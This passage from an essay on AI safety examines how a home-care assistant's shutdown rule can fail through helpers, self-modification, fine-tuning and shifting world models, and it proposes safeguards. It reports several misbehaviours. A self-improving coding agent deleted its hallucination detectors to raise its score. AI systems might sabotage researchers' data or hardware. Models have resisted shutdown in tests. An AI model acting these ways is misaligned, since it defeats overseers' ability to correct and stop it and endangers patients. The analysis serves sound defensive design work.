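An agent may also act through helpers, copies and new systems, and the rule protects patients only if these obey it too. Utility indifference doesn't ensure that they do because, as Soares and colleagues showed, an indifferent agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown working. Suppose the assistant needs a helper to look for a scarce medicine, and building in a shutdown mechanism would take one second, or about 12 exchanges. An indifferent assistant leaves the mechanism out, even if nobody could then stop the helper.

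But an agent that doesn't care whether its successors have the shutdown mechanism will pass it on if doing so takes even slightly less effort than leaving it out. Its developers could supply a template for successors with the mechanism already built in, so that removing it would take extra work. This would cover the kinds of successor the developers had anticipated, but not a new kind that the agent designed from scratch.

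Requiring the agent to pass on the rule, however much effort that takes, would create a different problem. Soares and colleagues expect that such an agent might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. An assistant could then miss the evening reminders because it was inspecting its helpers. The makers would have to decide how much work each check is worth, which Soares and colleagues leave open.

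Goldstein and Robinson, who are more optimistic about agents that seek shutdown, reply that a careful agent would build safe successors because an unsafe one could get in its way. That seems right for gross failures, but a successor can be safe for the agent that made it and still be unsafe for patients. A helper might stop whenever the assistant tells it to but ignore the same instruction from a nurse, and the assistant would have no reason to object.

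Even an agent that wants a safe successor has to establish that it has built one.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve a successor only after proving that it is safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb creates an obstacle to such proofs, even when the successor has exactly the same standards as the agent that builds it.

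Suppose the assistant places an order only if a proof system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, proves that the order is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same policy. Its reasoning runs into trouble as follows:

1. The successor will place an order only if T proves that the order is safe.
2. The assistant can't check those proofs in advance, because it doesn't know which orders the successor will consider.
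3. It therefore needs a general guarantee that if T proves an order safe, the order is safe.
4. The assistant can rely only on what T proves, so T itself would have to prove this guarantee.

Löb's theorem shows that a proof system T can't, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true. The theorem applies if T is strong enough for basic arithmetic and can reason about its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves S, then S" for some statement S, then T also proves S.

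To see why, suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Using a technique of Gödel's, logicians can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then S". If T proves L, then T also proves "T proves L", and from these two facts S can be derived in T. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Combined with the supposition, this gives "if T proves L, then S", which amounts to L. So T proves L, and therefore T proves S.

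Now let S be "a tenfold dose of heart medicine is safe". If T proved the guarantee for every order, it would prove it for this one, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that the tenfold dose is safe. A trustworthy T can't prove that, so an assistant that relies on one can't approve a successor this way, even though the successor would be just as careful.

One partial remedy is to give the successor a slightly weaker proof system, since a strong system can prove that some weaker ones are reliable. If T has 100 levels of this kind and each successor uses one fewer, the chain ends after 100 successors, or a little over three months for an assistant that replaces itself every night. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, but they thought these only partly solved the problem. They also left open how an agent that works with probabilities should judge changes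 to itself.

Another remedy is to require the assistant to prove less about its successor. Suppose every order, from any version of the assistant, has to pass through a small program that compares it with the prescription. The assistant then needs to prove only that its successor can't bypass or change that program. The proof doesn't assume that the successor's reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem causes no difficulty. The program protects patients from errors it can detect, such as the tenfold dose, but not from a comforting lie.

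The agent can also accept strong evidence instead of proof. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current goals. *Darwin Godel Machine*, a set of course notes, calls such proofs impossible in practice and describes a 2025 system by Zhang and colleagues that doesn't use them. The system is a coding agent that proposes edits to its own program, tests each new version on programming tasks, and keeps the improvements. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

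The notes also report that the agent raised its score by removing the markers that detected its hallucinations, or made-up results. The home-care assistant could lose its detector in the same way if its makers let it edit its own program and kept whichever version completed the most exchanges.

### Whether an AI system would want to improve itself

An agent that can't be sure its successor will share its goals might decide not to build one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor threatens the system that made it, for the same reasons that a highly capable AI might threaten people. He imagines an AI that was rewarded in training for making paperclips and came to value bending metal. It trains a better version with the same rewards, but the new version discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes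 more paperclips, but by the original system's goals it is a failure and a rival.

Exact copies would not be safe either if the goal refers to the system itself. An AI that values only the metal it bends itself gains nothing when a copy bends some, and the two compete for the same metal.

Salib argues that whether an AI system declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He expects it to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. AI progress would then level off at roughly human ability, at least if it were up to the AI systems. If alignment turns out to be easy, systems could improve themselves without that risk, but Salib argues that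 people would probably solve it soon too, which would make the situation less dangerous than it sounds.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that any capable system will improve itself as fast as it can, but it is weaker as a prediction. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the risk, but a system that can explain a risk may not act on it. He also sets aside systems that have no model of their own goals but that people use to improve AI. People decide when to train most current systems, and companies use AI to help build its replacements. If the makers of the home-care assistant retrain it every week, it makes little difference whether the assistant would have chosen to be retrained.

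A system that fears its successors might be worse for a self-termination rule than one that doesn't, because it would see a repair to the rule as a change that might produce a rival with different goals. Salib suggests that AI systems might stop people from building better ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this partly as protection against superintelligence, but the same methods could prevent the assistant's makers from correcting its threshold.

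### Rules that fade in training

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its rule because it can refuse changes. A language model normally cannot refuse when its developers train it further. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, regardless of the effect on the rule.

A trained-in rule is a tendency that depends on many of the model's parameters. Training for another purpose can alter the same parameters, so engineers can't lock the rule while they change the rest. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT, further training on ten harmful examples. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several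 generations old and newer models may be more robust, but the system's makers would have to test that for their own model.

Training a home-care assistant on patients' ratings could unintentionally weaken the rule. Suppose its makers train it each week on the exchanges that patients rated most highly. Patients rarely rate an assistant highly when it has just stopped working, so the training data will contain few examples of stopping. If each update makes the assistant 1% less likely than the previous version to stop when it should, a rule that always worked at the start of the year will work only 59% of the time by the end. A test that compared each version only with the previous week's could easily miss the decline.

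The original training may also have taught something other than the rule. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI had to collect keys to open chests. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the available keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an assistant that practised stopping in drills might have learned to stop when a message looks like a drill. It would still pass the drills after an update, but might keep running when a real patient was in danger.

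Language models have already acted against shutdown in tests, so the makers can't assume that the tendency to stop was strong to begin with.

### Rules that lose their meaning

A rule can also stop working with its wording intact if the system no longer describes the world in the rule's terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the model of the world that an agent uses to predict and evaluate its actions. His example is an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense, so its goal would no longer be well defined.

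A much more mundane change could cause a similar crisis for the home-care assistant. The constraint on its orders requires every order to be unsent, to match the prescription or to have a pharmacist's confirmation. Suppose the assistant reorganises its records and replaces single orders with "supply plans" that renew themselves each month. Its model then contains no orders, so no order can break the constraint, even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed. A plan for the wrong dose then goes through every month.

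The condition about family contact could fail more gradually. If the assistant starts writing daily messages to patients on their daughters' behalf, and its new concept of contact includes those messages, it will count more patients as being in regular contact with their families even as the daughters stop phoning.

De Blanc proposes a way to translate goals from an old model to a new one. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. The method links each new place to the old ones by probabilities, chosen so that each model predicts the movements and observations in the other as closely as possible. The value of a new place s is then

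U′(s) = Σ P(s₀ | s) × U(s₀)

where the sum runs over the old places s₀, P(s₀ | s) is the strength of the link and U is the old utility. In the best of ten runs, the two ends matched the old ends, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end. The middle place had no single counterpart, and the method split it almost equally between the two old inner places.

The split did no harm there because neither inner place had any value. If the goal had been to stand next to the left end, the middle place would have been worth about 0.5. A fractional value may be acceptable for a goal, but a shutdown rule must either trigger or not. If a supply plan corresponds half to an order and half to a reminder, somebody still has to decide whether a wrong plan should trigger a shutdown.

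De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He also considers defining goals entirely by the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, but finds this unsatisfactory because inputs are only a proxy for what people care about. For a shutdown rule, a proxy that keeps its meaning may be the better choice. "A pharmacist has reported a wrong dose" means the same thing before and after the assistant reorganises its records, as long as the report comes directly from the pharmacist and not through the assistant's own description of the event.

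### What the makers can require

The makers can keep the rule outside the part of the system that changes. A separate program would hold the trip condition, the detector, the list of helpers and the shutdown mechanism, and the assistant would not have permission to edit it. The tests and the software that scores them need the same protection, or the assistant could improve its results by editing them, as the coding agent did. This separation would prevent a careless edit or a training run from deleting the rule, but it would not remove an agent's incentive to get around it.

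Permission to run should also depend on the exact version. A computer can calculate a short code, or fingerprint, from the files that make up the assistant's model, program and tools, and any change to those files will almost certainly change the fingerprint. The separate program could refuse passwords to any version whose fingerprint is not on a list that people have approved. The same check could apply to every helper and copy, so a successor the assistant created without a shutdown mechanism would get no passwords and couldn't place orders.

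Some changes would not show up in the fingerprint. Notes that the assistant writes to itself can alter its behaviour while every file stays the same, so the makers would have to limit those notes and include them in the tests. If another company supplies the model, that company may replace it without telling anyone, so the makers would need a contract that requires notice and time to test the replacement.

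After each change, the makers should again plant wrong orders, trigger a shutdown and confirm that every helper stops. They should compare the results with those of the first approved version, since small weekly losses add up. They also need a fixed set of cases to check that the trip condition still means what it did originally. These could include the comforting lie, the wrong dose in a supply plan and the daughter whose messages the assistant writes. People would decide in advance which cases should meet the condition, and the makers would investigate whenever a new version's answers differed.

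This testing limits how often the makers can change the assistant. If each update needed the same trial as a restart, with 20,000 patients for four and a half days, weekly updates would keep the service in trial for almost two-thirds of the year. Monthly updates would reduce that to 54 days a year, but patients would wait longer for non-urgent repairs.
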